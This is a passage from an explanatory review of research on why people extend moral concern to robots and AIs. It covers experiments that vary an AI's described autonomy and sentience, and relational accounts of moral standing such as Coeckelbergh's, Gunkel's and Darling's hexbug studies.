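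People can also see less mind in something when that suits what they are doing. Gray, Young and Waytz describe an experiment in which participants who had to eat beef jerky later saw less mind in cows than those who had to eat cashews. Someone whose job is to dismantle robots might likewise come to see less feeling in them, and a survey would then show both low concern for robots and low perceived experience.

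Mediation analyses don't solve this problem, because they assume which variable influences which. In Küster and Swiderska's analysis, the burn raised perceived mind through perceived pain and empathy. The capacity for pain is usually one of the items that measure perceived experience, so its association with other feelings is unsurprising.

People's view of a robot's mind and their moral concern for it probably influence each other. If so, the correlations from the 2007 and 2025 surveys overstate how much people's concern would change if only their view of its mind changed. To estimate that effect, researchers have to vary the mind a robot appears to have and measure how much concern changes.

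### Autonomous or sentient

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, published in December 2025, reports four experiments of this kind with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the first experiment, Corion was described as either able or unable to set its own goals and turn itself on. In the second, it was described as either having or lacking sensations, moods and emotions. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had told it that it was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

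The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations.

| Measure | Autonomous against not (254 people) | Sentient against not (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perceived in Corion | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Belief that robots and AIs deserve respectful treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Belief that fairness applies to robots and AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Belief that robots and AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
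| Support for banning advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

Only the first row is about Corion. The other questions were about robots and AIs in general, which partly explains why the effects on them were so much smaller. Someone can decide that Corion deserves fair treatment without changing their mind about other robots. The effect in the first row is also inflated, because half of the questions about mind concerned emotions and feelings, which the description had just attributed to the sentient Corion.

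Each description also affected how people rated the other capacity. People who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy 1.64 standard deviations higher, although the text had not mentioned autonomy. The researchers therefore specified both capacities in the third and fourth experiments, which had 741 and 1,451 participants. In these experiments, sentience raised perceived mind much more than autonomy did. Autonomy, but not sentience, increased the belief that robots and AIs may harm people. Readers in the second experiment may therefore have felt threatened because they assumed that a machine with feelings would also act on its own.

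Autonomy and feelings each raised moral concern slightly, but an AI with both received no more concern than one with feelings alone. Autonomy's effect is a problem for typecasting, which predicts that more agency should make the AI seem less of a patient. A defender could reply that the AI, Corion, had done nothing good or evil and so was not a moral agent. But autonomy raised concern even when the text said that the AI had no feelings, which also contradicts the simpler prediction that only experience brings protection.

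These results are about an AI assistant without a body, so they apply to robots only by extension. However, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* cites direct evidence about robots from earlier work, in which describing a robot as autonomous made people see robots as a greater threat to human safety, jobs and identity.

### Moral standing without a mind

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that people's concern for a robot depends on what they think it can do or feel. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the corresponding view in ethics, that a robot has moral standing only if it has certain properties, such as sentience. They argue that standing comes from social relationships.

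*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes Gunkel's account of moral standing from Coeckelbergh's. In Gunkel's account, people must respond to others "even before we know anything at all about them", and moral status emerges from that response. Coeckelbergh gives robots an indirect standing. People matter in themselves, so a robot can matter because they value it.

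This view concerns what people owe robots, so surveys of attitudes cannot prove or refute it. But experiments can test whether people care more about robots they have a relationship with, even when they see no more mind in them than in other robots.

Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, recounts experiments by Kate Darling that seem to support this. In one, people named and played with some robots, and most then hesitated when they had to "torture and kill" them. In another, people who had to smash hexbugs, which are insect-like toy robots, hesitated more if they had heard a personal name or a backstory for the robot. A name might create a bond, but the backstory gave the robot lifelike qualities, so people may have hesitated because it seemed to have a mind.

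Anecdotes raise the same difficulty. Küster and Swiderska mention soldiers who developed strong feelings for the robots that cleared explosives for them, and the hitchhiking robot Hitchbot, which vandals wrecked in 2015 as it crossed the United States. The soldiers had a history with their robots and the vandals presumably had none with Hitchbot, which fits the relational view. But the vandals may also have seen less mind in Hitchbot than the soldiers saw in their robots.

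Lima and colleagues tested the relational view with AI programs that generate images. In one study, 140 people viewed and judged such images, and in the other, 263 people saw images that the researchers presented as more or less valuable. Neither experience changed how much moral standing people gave the program. People who had first thought about the program's mind judged its art less favorably, which suggests that beliefs about minds influence how people respond to a machine. But looking at a program's pictures is a very limited relationship, so the result is weak evidence about how people would regard a robot they had lived with for a year.

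*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) compares mental capacities with other grounds for moral concern. In this experiment, 1,163 people judged how wrong it would be to harm AIs whose descriptions varied in 11 features. All 11 increased moral concern, and the largest effects came from a human-like body and from prosocial qualities, such as cooperating with people and making moral judgments. A body is not a mental capacity, and cooperation partly concerns how an AI treats others. People also seem to think it is more wrong to harm an AI that does good. This is hard to reconcile with typecasting, which Gray and Wegner used to explain why people would rather inflict pain on someone who does good than on someone who does nothing.

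People can also object to cruelty toward a robot out of concern for humans. Lima and colleagues describe Darling's argument that society should protect social robots so that people don't learn to be cruel to one another. In the 2024 replications, people thought less well of someone who harmed a robot than of someone who treated it kindly. A person who agrees that it is wrong to kick a robot may therefore be judging the kicker, and may think the robot feels nothing.
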